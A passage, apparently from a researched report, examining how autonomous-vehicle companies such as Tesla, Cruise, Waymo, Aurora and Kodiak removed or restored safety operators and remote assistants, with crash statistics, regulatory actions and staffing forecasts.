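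If the benchmark is right, the 3/*n* rule puts Tesla's injury rate below a third of the human rate (3 ÷ 9) and its airbag rate below three-quarters of it (3 ÷ 4). The injury result is meaningful, but the airbag result is modest. Going 3.1 million miles without a death is almost no evidence about the death rate, because it is consistent with a rate 80 times the national average.

The figures leave out the first seven months in Austin, when a monitor was on board. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) counts nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, one of which involved a minor injury. Jacobs compares this with one crash every 200,000 miles for human drivers, a rate that includes an allowance for unreported crashes.

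That comparison is unfair to Tesla, since federal rules make companies report contacts that a motorist would ignore. IIHS found only 22% of the 736 automated-vehicle incidents it reviewed were likely police-reportable crashes. If the same share applied to Tesla, two of its nine incidents would count, or one every 250,000 miles. Jacobs puts the human rate for police-reported crashes at one every 500,000 miles, so Tesla's rate would still be about twice as high. Tesla's true share is probably above 22%, because the government narrowed its reporting rules in 2025. Two crashes are too few to measure a rate precisely, but this record does not strongly support removing the monitor.

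Motorhead argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have since been rising faster than its miles. Tesla could still have a record with no injuries if the crashes are mostly scrapes, but the trend would be a reason not to assume that the cars improve steadily as the fleet grows. The federal regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's two-seat Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

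### Cruise, 2023

Companies publish crash rates for places where they have already removed the operator. When they have to put an operator back, outsiders learn something about what was missing from the argument for removing one.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. An operator who had seen her fall would have kept the car still.

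California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the DMV concluded that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so Cruise never resumed driverless operation.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

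Waymo's reversal was narrower. It concerned one kind of road and, above all, one kind of mistake, which its cars made at least 24 times in 2026:

| Date | Entries into closed areas | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Temporary freeway restrictions |
| 18 May | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, between cones | Halt to freeway driving, recall of 3,871 vehicles, new software |
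| 1 October to 6 November | Eight, including three cars on US 101 near Burlingame | Narrower operating domain |
| 9 November | Three | California's order, halt to freeway rides everywhere, recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo described the first two rounds in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA. The automated driving system (ADS) either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. It began carrying paying riders on freeways again on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

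The fix did not last, and cars began entering closures again in October. On 6 November Waymo changed its operating domain to keep its cars away from closures. Infobae (2026) reports that three more cars drove through coned-off lanes three days later.

Also on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers blocked it with their vehicles and that it then stayed back with the other traffic.

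California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and citing the construction workers in the closed lanes. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the DMV will consider lifting the freeway ban.

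The order applied only in California, but on the same day Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It told the Associated Press that it was continuing freeway tests "with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Service on city streets continued as before.

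Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, and it covers the company's entire driverless fleet. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The second recall that day concerned police officers' hand signals at junctions, and Waymo had already updated the software for it.

According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries and called them "largely isolated incidents". The company said in May that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, 11 entries in 40 days is about one for every 36,000 trips through a construction zone. Most of those zones were probably on slower streets, which would make the failure rate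 on freeways higher.

Seven cars made the same mistake on the same day, so "isolated" is the wrong word. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one misjudges a scene, the next to arrive is likely to misjudge it too. This also undermines the 3/*n* rule, which treats crashes as independent. A fleet can go millions of miles without a certain failure and then have several in an hour. Nobody was hurt, but that is little reassurance when a car enters a lane where people may be working on foot.

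An update's success in simulation isn't enough to show that such a problem is fixed. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 was similar. The federal regulator is investigating whether that remedy failed, and most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

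### Why didn't remote assistants stop the cars?

Waymo had remote assistants on duty throughout, and they deal with roadworks regularly. The cars most likely requested help too late or not at all, because nothing prompts a car to request help if it hasn't recognised that a lane is closed. This fits the cause Waymo gave, but Waymo did not state in its July filing whether any of the 13 cars requested help or, if one did, what an assistant answered.

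According to the filing, along with the new software, Waymo made operational changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. Assistants could evidently do less for such a car before. Waymo didn't specify what they could do, or whether the added capability would have kept a car from entering a zone or only got it out sooner.

Elliot Slade was a passenger in a Waymo that drove through freeway roadworks in the Bay Area in May, with police behind it. He told CBS News in *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo* that the car accelerated for roughly 20 seconds, that "no one was picking up", and that a Waymo representative spoke to him only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over. At the 70 mph he mentions, a car covers more than 600 metres in 20 seconds. If an assistant had needed ten seconds to look and reply, the car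 would already have covered half that distance.

SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over the car before the episode began. Waymo has not confirmed this and maintains that its remote staff don't drive. Both accounts would be true if an assistant had sent the car advice earlier without speaking to the passengers, but no published evidence shows that anyone did. Infobae's report on the October and November entries notes that remote help can't always cope with sudden changes on fast roads, but doesn't say whether any of these cars requested it.

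A safety operator could have seen the cones and braked without waiting for a request, but only if they were still paying attention after the car had handled thousands of construction zones correctly.

### Removed in one place, restored in another

Waymo responded to the ban by withdrawing its taxi service from freeways rather than putting operators in the cars, and used operators only for testing. It also responded to floods in May by suspending service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. The related recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Shrinking the operating domain is quicker than recruiting and training hundreds of operators, and much cheaper as long as few trips are lost.

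In late November 2026, a Waymo could carry passengers through San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, but it could not take the freeway to the airport. An identical car on a test run might have a specialist in that seat. Tesla's cars in Austin had no one in the driver's seat, while those in California all had a driver, partly for legal reasons. A company removes the safety operator for a particular set of roads, speeds and conditions, and can bring one back for any of them. If it keeps adding new roads, speeds or conditions, it will keep needing operators, even if most of its fleet no longer carries them.

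## When has the person left the truck cab?

Waymo could give up freeways in November 2026 and still run a taxi service on city streets, but a long-haul trucking company earns its money on freeways. If someone doubts that a truck is ready, the company can park it or put a person in the cab. Aurora put a person in the driver's seat less than three weeks after launching its driverless service in Texas, and kept one there for the next 14 months.

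### Aurora's trucks, April 2025 to October 2026

Aurora hauled freight with safety operators for more than four years, over about three million miles, before it sent a truck out without one. On 1 May 2025, Aurora (2025) announced that it had begun regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston and that its trucks had covered over 1,200 miles without a driver. Chris Urmson, its chief executive, rode in the back seat on the first trip. Aurora briefed federal and Texas agencies beforehand but decided for itself that the trucks were ready, by closing its safety case.

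The trucks were Peterbilts, a PACCAR brand. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* notes that someone had removed or covered the Peterbilt logo in the launch photographs. On 14 May a short-seller, who would profit if Aurora's shares fell, suggested that Aurora and PACCAR disagreed about the timing.

Two days later, Urmson (2025) wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR had requested a person in the driver's seat because of "certain prototype parts" in its base vehicle. He didn't name the parts, and PACCAR declined to comment. An observer had already been riding in the back on some trips. According to Axios, Aurora did this when it expected bad weather, which its system could not yet handle. If the weather turned bad, the truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then drive it the rest of the way. After PACCAR's request,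 the observer moved to the front, but Urmson said this person "will not operate the vehicle".

It is hard to see what PACCAR gained from an observer who would never touch the controls, since that person could not have protected anybody if, for instance, a steering part failed. PACCAR may have expected the observer to act in an emergency, or it may have worried mainly about its own liability and reputation. Aurora was right to call these trips driverless under SAE's definition if the observer had no duty to take over, but they were closer to supervised testing if the observer would have grabbed the wheel.

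| Period | Trucks | Who was aboard on "driverless" trips | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | Peterbilt | Nobody in the driver's seat; someone in the back on some trips | Over 6,000 by mid-May 2025 |
| Mid-May 2025 to July 2026 | Peterbilt | Observer in the driver's seat | Nearly 440,000 by the end of June 2026 |
| From 22 July 2026 | International LT | Nobody needed; a roadside specialist sometimes in the back on longer routes | Over 500,000 by early October 2026 |

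Aurora's own shareholder letters confirm the middle row. The *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported more than 250,000 driverless miles but described operation "without a partner-requested observer" as still to come. The *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), from May, reported more than 370,000 driverless miles and still described operation without an observer as a future step. Both letters therefore counted miles with an observer at the wheel as driverless.

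Aurora (2026) gave the June total when it launched the International trucks, and Financial Express (2026) quotes the October total from a company post. Adding the miles before mid-May 2025 to those after June 2026 gives roughly 66,000 with nobody in the driver's seat, or 13% of the total. That is probably too high, because the older trucks ran for at least part of July. The number of miles with nobody aboard must be lower still, but Aurora's totals don't list those miles separately.

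The fleet was also small. Aurora had three driverless trucks in July 2025, when it began driving at night (Aurora, 2025). It had ten in December and then reduced the number to prepare for the new model.

Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that the International trucks don't need a person in the cab. A company spokeswoman said the roadside specialists who sometimes ride in the back are not observers and have nothing to do with the driving. Seeing a person in an Aurora truck is therefore weak evidence that anyone is supervising it.

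### How a manufacturer can overrule the developer

Aurora owned the Peterbilts and had approved them itself, but it deferred to PACCAR, which built them. Urmson said Aurora was respecting a partner's request. PACCAR also had leverage, because Aurora had said at its launch that it could deploy trucks at scale only by working with manufacturers. The two companies now plan to build trucks with a third generation of Aurora's hardware. Production of that hardware should begin in the second half of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

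Volvo has similar power over its own trucks. Its VNL Autonomous carries the same generation of Aurora hardware as the International, but Aurora (2026) said in July that Volvo did not plan to start driverless operation until the first quarter of 2027. Volvo first had to finish validating the truck's own firmware, the software built into its basic systems. In the summer of 2026, Aurora's system could therefore operate with an empty driver's seat in International's trucks but not in Volvo's.

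An insurer could keep a person in the cab by refusing to cover an empty one, and a customer could do so by requiring a person in its contract. Either could do this without showing that the ADS was unsafe, if it decided that the risk to its own business was too high. State rules can also keep a person in the cab. Aurora runs trucks without drivers in Texas but has applied to test in California with drivers aboard, as the rules there require.

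Keeping an observer in the cab is expensive because the truck then saves no labour. In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora's revenue was about $1 million, and the service cost $6 million to provide. Its revenue forecast of $14 million to $16 million for the year depended on running trucks without observers.

### An observer on a 17-hour trip

In February 2026 Aurora added a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. At an average of 60 mph, the trip takes nearly 17 hours, which exceeds the federal limit of 11 hours' driving. It was unclear whether that limit applied to an observer who sat at the wheel without driving.

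Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) cites John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of roadside inspectors and other enforcement officials. He said limits on driving time would apply to a safety driver who might have to intervene, but not to an observer in a Level 4 truck who had no interaction with the vehicle. Aurora also told Overdrive that its observers were exempt from these limits. They still had to follow the rules on time spent on duty because they held commercial licences, and company policy gave them meal and toilet breaks.

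Two people in the same seat could therefore work very different hours, depending on what each is supposed to do in an emergency. A roadside inspector can't see that difference and would have to rely on the company's description of the job. The rule also gives companies an incentive to assign the observer no safety duty. But a limit on hours makes sense for anyone who has a safety duty, since people struggle to stay vigilant for even an hour.

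Federal rules also bar truckers from driving after their 14th hour on duty, so an observer in the 15th hour couldn't legally drive the truck out of a storm. Bad weather restricted Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. The software released in February extended those operations to rain, fog and heavy wind, which should reduce the need for an observer to take over.

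With nobody in the cab, working hours no longer matter and the truck doesn't have to stop for meals. Those stops had used up part of the time Aurora hoped to save on the route.

### The driver's other jobs

A truck driver is also the vehicle's inspector, loader's assistant and first mechanic. When the cab is empty, that work passes to several people and a few machines:

| Duty | Who does it when no driver is aboard |
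|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck, coupling the trailer | People at the terminal or the customer's yard |
| Securing the cargo | Whoever loads the trailer, before departure |
| Refuelling | People at the ends of the route; Aurora began supervised tests at truck stops in spring 2026 |
| Passing through weigh stations | The ADS, so far in supervised tests |
| Warning traffic after a stop | Flashing beacons on the cab |
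| Dealing with the police | Support staff, whom officers contact from the roadside |
| Repairing a tyre or other breakdown | A company employee sent to the truck, or a specialist already aboard |
| Local delivery and contact with the customer | Often the carrier's own drivers |

Inspection and coupling are fairly easy to hand to other staff, because they happen where staff already work. Problems on the road are harder. A driver can notice a loose strap during a stop and tighten it, but a truck with no one aboard has to detect the problem with sensors or keep driving with the strap loose. After a blowout, the wait depends on how far away the nearest employee is, which is why Aurora sometimes sends a specialist along on longer routes.

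Aurora told Senator Markey that remote assistants can't drive a disabled truck away, because the truck's design doesn't allow remote operation. At most, Aurora says, they can ask the truck to pull onto the shoulder.

Besides contact details, the emergency plan that Texas requires must explain how to move the truck safely and arrange towing. This gives officers some of the information a driver would have told them. The trucks also can't communicate by sounding their own horns, according to a Financial Express report citing The Wall Street Journal.

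### Warning triangles without anyone to place them

The clearest conflict between an empty cab and federal law was the rule that a driver must set out warning devices, such as three reflective triangles, within ten minutes of stopping on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than normal traffic. One goes about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, and the other two go about 100 feet ahead of and behind it. If a curve, hill or other obstruction within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must place a device 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

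An observer could do this, so the rule was less of an obstacle while PACCAR's request stood. Without an observer, Aurora would have needed roadside crews within ten minutes of every possible stop. A crew driving at 60 mph could travel ten miles in either direction in that time, so a 1,000-mile route would need about 50 crews on duty, even if each crew left immediately.

Aurora and Waymo had asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US regulator of truck safety, refused in a decision published in December 2024 (FMCSA, 2024). Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after receiving a three-month waiver, which the agency said it would reissue if Aurora kept to the terms (FMCSA, 2025). In October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption, which other operators of Level 4 trucks can also use if they notify the agency.

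The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026) describes the conditions of the exemption. The beacons must be amber and visible from the front and rear. They must start flashing as soon as possible and within five minutes, half the time a driver has, and the ordinary hazard lights must stay on. A company must report within five days any crash that happens while the beacons are required, and must report on its operations every year. The agency had criticised the earlier request for lacking "necessary monitoring controls", according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). The reporting requirements address at least part of that objection.

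Aurora had little practical evidence that beacons could replace warning triangles. During the first waiver, 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, but their beacons flashed for less than ten hours in total (Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026)). Aurora reported no faults. Ten hours is enough to show that the lights usually come on when they should, but collisions with stopped trucks are too rare for it to show how often motorists would hit one with beacons instead of triangles. Aurora also cited research, but the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) objected that the studies didn't cover enough kinds of weather, road and lighting.

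OOIDA's best point, raised in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), is about curves and hills. On a straight road, the position of the triangles matters little, because a car at 65 mph covers 100 feet in about a second and its driver can probably see a high, flashing light from much farther away. The crest of a hill may hide that light until the car is too close to stop. A triangle 500 feet back gives the driver about five seconds' warning and some 150 metres to stop, slightly more than the 120 metres the car needs in the earlier example.

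OOIDA also asked what would happen if the truck lost power or rolled onto its side. The regulator replied that people misplace triangles too, or can't place them after a crash, and that it had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often. The comparison is fair, but a lack of data is a weak reason to expect equal safety. The crash reports should eventually provide that data. Until then, it would be sensible to send a crew with triangles whenever a truck stops near a bend or crest.

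Other groups were divided. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026) wrote that beacons make a stopped truck more visible, including to officers. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026) reports that the Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption "regulatory malpractice" because the companies had provided so little information.

### From terminal to terminal

Many of these duties are easier to manage if the truck travels only between two staffed terminals. In this arrangement, called hub-to-hub service, a local driver brings a loaded trailer to a terminal near the freeway. Workers there couple it to a self-driving truck, which takes it to a terminal near the destination, and another local driver makes the delivery. Volvo's service for the logistics company DSV runs between Aurora's terminals in Dallas and Houston.

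In hub-to-hub service, human drivers do a larger share of the work than their share of the miles. In a hypothetical trip, a self-driving truck covers 240 miles of freeway at 60 mph, and local drivers cover 15 miles at each end at 20 mph. The local drivers cover only 11% of the distance but account for 1.5 of the 5.5 driving hours, or 27%. They may also unload the goods and talk to the customer. McLane, which supplies restaurants, says its drivers will concentrate on this last part of the journey.

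The drawback is that each trailer changes hands twice. Aurora expected to earn most of its 2026 revenue from trips between customers' own sites instead. One example is a 60-mile route in West Texas, where its trucks are to haul sand for Detmar Logistics for more than 20 hours a day. About 12 of those miles are on ordinary roads. Detmar's trucks began with safety operators, whom Aurora planned to remove once the new model was ready.

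If a self-driving truck goes straight to the customer's site, no local driver is needed for the journey, but somebody at the site still has to load, inspect and couple the trailer.

### Kodiak, Volvo and Waabi

Aurora's competitors have also removed people from some kinds of route before others:

| Operation | Route | Who was aboard in autumn 2026 | Stated condition for removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
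| Aurora, International trucks | Freeways between cities in the southern US | Nobody needed | Aurora's own safety case |
| Volvo with Aurora | Freeways, including Dallas–Houston | A person, until at least early 2027 | Volvo must judge it appropriate after evaluating "all factors" |
| Volvo with Waabi | Freight service in Texas | Observer in the driver's seat | The same general statement by Volvo |
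| Kodiak for IKEA | Highway freight | Safety observer, with removal planned within months | Completion of Kodiak's testing and validation work |
| Kodiak for Atlas | Sand hauling that began on private roads | Nobody on the driverless trucks | Kodiak's approval for that type of route |

FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) describes the Waabi arrangement and Kodiak's two lines of work. Private roads are an easier place to start because they have less traffic and no members of the public driving past at 70 mph. Success there is useful evidence that the truck is mechanically reliable, but weaker evidence that it can handle merging or roadworks on a freeway.

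Kodiak delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with what it called a safety observer aboard (Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026)). Kodiak calls the next stage "unsupervised", so that person was probably closer to a safety operator than to Aurora's observer. In China, a developer may also need to persuade officials that the truck can run without a person aboard, given the national guidelines on safety officers in trucks.

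None of the conditions in the table is a number that an outsider could check, such as a maximum rate of dangerous errors. Kodiak comes closest to publishing one. According to FleetOwner, Kodiak's readiness measure for driverless highway service had reached 96% in October 2026.

That percentage tracks progress through Kodiak's testing and validation checklists. If the lists had 1,000 equally weighted tasks, a score of 96% would mean that Kodiak had completed 960. The last 40 might be the hardest, so more than 4% of the work could remain. The score is useful for following the company's schedule, but it doesn't measure the probability that a trip will be safe. Like a safety case, it leaves out any hazard that nobody listed. Even 100% would show only that Kodiak had met its own requirements, but a safety case would also have to explain why those requirements are sufficient.

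### What 500,000 miles can show

Aurora says its system has caused no collisions in its driverless miles. If a type of event does not occur in 500,000 miles, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence only that it happens less often than about 6 times per million miles, or once every 167,000 miles.

That limit is fairly high for a working truck. Aurora's trucks for the carrier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week, or about 208,000 a year. At the limit, each would have slightly more than one such event a year, and the fleet of 200 that Aurora planned for the end of 2026 would have about 250. The true rate could be far lower, but the trucks haven't yet driven enough miles to show that. Showing that their death rate is below the US average would take 250 million miles without a death, which 200 trucks would need about six years to drive at Werner's pace.

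The limit is weaker still if the observers would have intervened. Counting only the roughly 66,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat raises it to about 45 per million miles. Aurora also decides which collisions to attribute to its system, so its report of no collisions caused doesn't mean its trucks had no collisions.

By the end of April 2026, Aurora had driven over 5.3 million commercial miles, most of them with a safety operator. Takeover records from those miles would help outsiders judge the risk of an empty cab much better than the driverless miles alone.

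## Will remote supervision disappear too?

An Aurora truck can now haul freight through Texas with nobody in the cab, but assistants in Coppell and Pittsburgh are still on duty in case it requests help. Developers expect each vehicle to request help less often as their software improves. People often combine this forecast with two others, that each worker will cover more vehicles and that companies will employ fewer remote workers. If fleets grow as fast as their owners plan, the most likely result for the rest of this decade is that the first two forecasts come true but the number of remote workers does not fall.

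### How the forecasts come apart

The staffing example used an invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each requesting help once an hour for one minute. If that fleet grew tenfold while better software cut each vehicle's requests to a fifth, the total workload would double.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests per vehicle-hour | 1 | 0.2 |
| Assistants busy on average | 16.7 | 33.3 |
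| Assistants on duty, to start 95% of requests within 10 seconds | 23 | 41 |
| Vehicles per assistant | 43 | 244 |

This company could truthfully announce that its vehicles need 80% less help and that each assistant covers more than five times as many vehicles, but it would still have to hire because it needs 18 more people on every shift.

Aurora plans to grow faster. Land Line reports that the company expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and has previously said it expects 30,000 by 2030, which is 150 times as many. For the workload to stay level, requests per truck would have to fall by 99.3%, or about 71% a year for four years.

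| Fall in requests per truck, 2026 to 2030 | Workload in 2030, compared with the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 150 times as much |
| Fivefold | 30 times as much |
| By half every year (16-fold) | About 9 times as much |
| 150-fold | The same |

### What outsiders can see of the trend

In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that improvements to its cars had "materially reduced" requests per mile, that it expected this to continue, and that staffing would change accordingly. It didn't give the rate for any date. It also wrote that requests don't grow one-to-one with miles, so the total may still be rising.

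Waymo's cars drove about 427,000 miles in California in January 2024 and at least 9.0 million in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles robotaxi companies' filings with the state's utilities regulator. For the number of requests in California to have stayed level, the rate per mile would have had to fall by 95% over that period. "Materially reduced" could describe a fall of 95% or of 30%, so the phrase doesn't establish whether the number of requests has risen.

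Motional's figures are consistent with an equally wide range. Unusual stationary obstacles fell from 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to 6% by early 2026. If all the other kinds stayed as frequent, 100 interactions in 2022 would have become about 11, a fall of 89%. But the total could also have stayed at 100 while the other kinds grew from 10 to 94, perhaps because the cars now drive in harder places. Motional seems to mean something closer to the first, since it cites the change as a measurable improvement, but only the totals could confirm that.

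California already collects the figures best suited to a public series. The state's utilities regulator, CPUC (2024), requires robotaxi companies to report "stoppage events", in which a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. This leaves out every request that somebody answers quickly. Waymo has also objected that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. But the definition is the same for every company, so May Mobility's complaint that request rates aren't comparable doesn't apply. Waymo keeps the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential, except the data for the afternoon and evening of the San Francisco blackout.

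Zoox's filings disclose more. For April to June 2026, Platform Aeronaut lists 935 stoppage records for its driverless cars and 671 for cars with a person in charge on board. Together they drove about 197,000 miles, so a car got stuck about once every 123 miles. The published mileage doesn't separate the two groups, but the driverless cars must have averaged at least one stoppage every 211 miles. One quarter can't show a trend, but a few more would make the first public record of whether a fleet is getting stuck less often.

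Older figures don't provide a useful baseline. Senator Markey's office cites a 2021 press report in which a former Waymo remote operator described intervening around 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The office calls the gap unexplained. The operator's figure is given without the number of cars involved, and the two counts may not cover the same kind of event.

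Requests for remote help per mile are very probably falling. Waymo and Motional both describe improvement, and WeRide's assistants in China went from overseeing 10 vehicles each to 40 in about two years. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the need for help has halved or fallen twentyfold.

### Learning from each answer

Motional describes how a request can help prevent the next one. A person reviews a path past an obstacle. Engineers then combine that path with the car's recordings to create training data, which they can use to improve every car in the fleet.

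This works best for situations that keep recurring. Suppose half of a fleet's requests come from ten common situations and the other half from 10,000 rare ones. Engineers could halve the requests by fixing the ten common ones, but to halve them again they would have to fix 5,000 of the rare ones. Each new city also adds situations, and Zoox gives its tacticians extra training when it expands its service area.

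A model that could reason about a scene it had never encountered would break that pattern, and several recent projects attempt this. *SteerVLA* (2026) uses a model trained on driving to reason about a scene and choose a general action, such as slowing down behind a blocked vehicle. In one example, a nearby vehicle does not give way during a lane change. SteerVLA reacts in time, while an earlier system, SimLingo, collides. An off-the-shelf model could roughly describe such a scene but struggled to decide what the car should do at that moment. These selected cases show what is possible, but not how often the system fails.

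*AutoAgent0* (2026) comes closer to automating the remote assistant. When a safety check rejects all the car's ordinary plans, a model that handles both images and text selects a type of recovery manoeuvre. The software then searches for a suitable version of it and verifies the path before the car moves. Waymo also separates suggesting a path from checking it, but here software does both. If no path passes the check, the car brakes and still needs somebody to get it moving.

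Other research aims to make the human worker faster. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that runs in a data centre and helps remote operators decide which vehicle needs attention first. Each car sends the model a message with nearby lane markings, the positions and predicted paths of other road users, and its own planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the raw camera images. The model describes the scene in words, assesses the plan, and scores the urgency from 0 (safe and efficient) through 5 (safe but inefficient) to 10 (immediate danger).

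To train and test the model, Peng and colleagues took scenes from recorded human driving and replaced the driver's manoeuvres with plausible but wrong ones, such as accelerating instead of holding a steady speed. Its rate of intervention failures was 19.9% lower than that of a general model given the same information as text. The model takes 4.4 seconds on average to answer, and a truck at 65 mph covers nearly 130 metres in that time, so the model can't prevent a sudden crash. It also receives only what the car has detected. If a car fails to recognise that cones close a lane, the closure may be missing from the message, and the model would have no basis for raising an alarm.

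FleetAgent leaves the guidance to people. *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also keeps a remote human for cases such as a police officer's complex hand gestures and unusual construction zones. It proposes using AI to give that person a clearer view and let them instruct the car in ordinary language. So far, this research supports a forecast of more vehicles per worker better than a forecast of no workers.

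A person's answer is useful partly because people and software tend to fail on different scenes. In the earlier school-bus example, a "No" from an assistant who is right 99 times in 100 cut the chance that the signals were active from 60% to about 1.5%. If a company replaced the assistant with a second AI model trained on much the same data, that model might be right only 80% of the time on scenes that the first model could not resolve. Its "No" would leave the chance at 27%, far too high to drive on.

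That is a reason to test an AI assistant on difficult scenes, and it may well pass. A company can run a model through thousands of recorded encounters with school buses overnight, which it can't do with a new employee. The human assistant in Austin got the answer wrong, and if the model makes fewer mistakes than people do, accuracy is no longer a reason to have people answer that type of question.

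### Work that better driving would leave behind

Much of what remote staff do has little to do with how well the vehicle drives.

| Work | What better driving software would do to it |
|---|---|
| Finding a way round cones or a parked van | Remove most of it |
| Confirming what a dark signal or a flashing light means | Remove most of it, once the company trusts the car to proceed without a check |
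| Checking whether a cabin is clean or empty | Nothing, though cabin cameras and image recognition could take it over |
| Helping passengers | Reduce interrupted trips, but not illness, lost property or fear |
| Dealing with crashes | Reduce those the vehicle causes; other drivers will still hit it |
| Talking to police and fire crews | Reduce it a little |
| Arranging towing and repairs | Almost nothing |
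| Approving manoeuvres where the law assigns this to a person | Nothing until the law changes |

The law requires some of this work. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes a rule requiring each vehicle to carry a two-way voice device that lets emergency officers reach a remote human operator. A company in California therefore needs people on call even if its cars never request help. German law also requires a technical supervisor, even if the vehicle rarely needs one.

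These tasks also take longer than answering a question. Suppose one request in 100 turns into an incident that takes a worker 20 minutes, while the other 99 take half a minute each. Incidents then make up 20 of every 69.5 minutes of work, so 29% of the work per vehicle would remain even if software eliminated all the other requests. A fleet that had meanwhile grown 150-fold would have 43 times as much work as before. The numbers are invented, and automated help lines or fewer crashes would lower the total. But for Aurora's workload to stay level, the part that software can't remove would have to be no more than 1/150 of the present work per truck.

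Waymo already has a separate team that contacts passengers when the car detects that a trip has been interrupted. It also told California's regulator that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call for its most serious incidents.

Developers' strongest argument that remote supervision will decline is cost, but the less supervision the cars need, the less money there is to save by removing it. Waymo's 70 remote workers on duty put in 11,760 hours a week for 400,000 trips, or 1.8 minutes per trip. The cars drive about 10 miles for each trip, counting empty miles, which takes 40 minutes at 15 mph. Removing the driver therefore saved about 40 minutes of paid work per trip, and removing every remote worker would save less than two more minutes. A service with three vehicles per worker, as WeRide reportedly had in Saudi Arabia, has a much stronger incentive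 to cut remote staff.

Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman both distrust the companies' account of remote assistance. Cummings argues that the companies' unpublished figures on how often the cars request help would show how limited the cars are. If she is right, the companies will need remote assistants for longer than they suggest. The website Human Progress argues that Waymo's ratio of 70 people to 3,000 cars proves the system handles the vast majority of situations alone. But that ratio would also be possible if each car needed an answer every few miles, so it doesn't refute Cummings.

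Koopman worries more about a car that needs help but doesn't request it. By that argument, a falling request rate is good only if the cars' undetected mistakes are falling too. Waymo recently reduced how often its cars request confirmation at traffic lights that have lost power, a change it made after the blackout. But after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring, it gave remote assistants more ability to help. Serious failures may keep creating work for people even as routine requests disappear.

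Koopman's and Cummings's objections are reasons to doubt that the job will disappear quickly, but they aren't evidence that the request rate has stopped falling. Neither critic has better access to the figures than anyone else outside the companies.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

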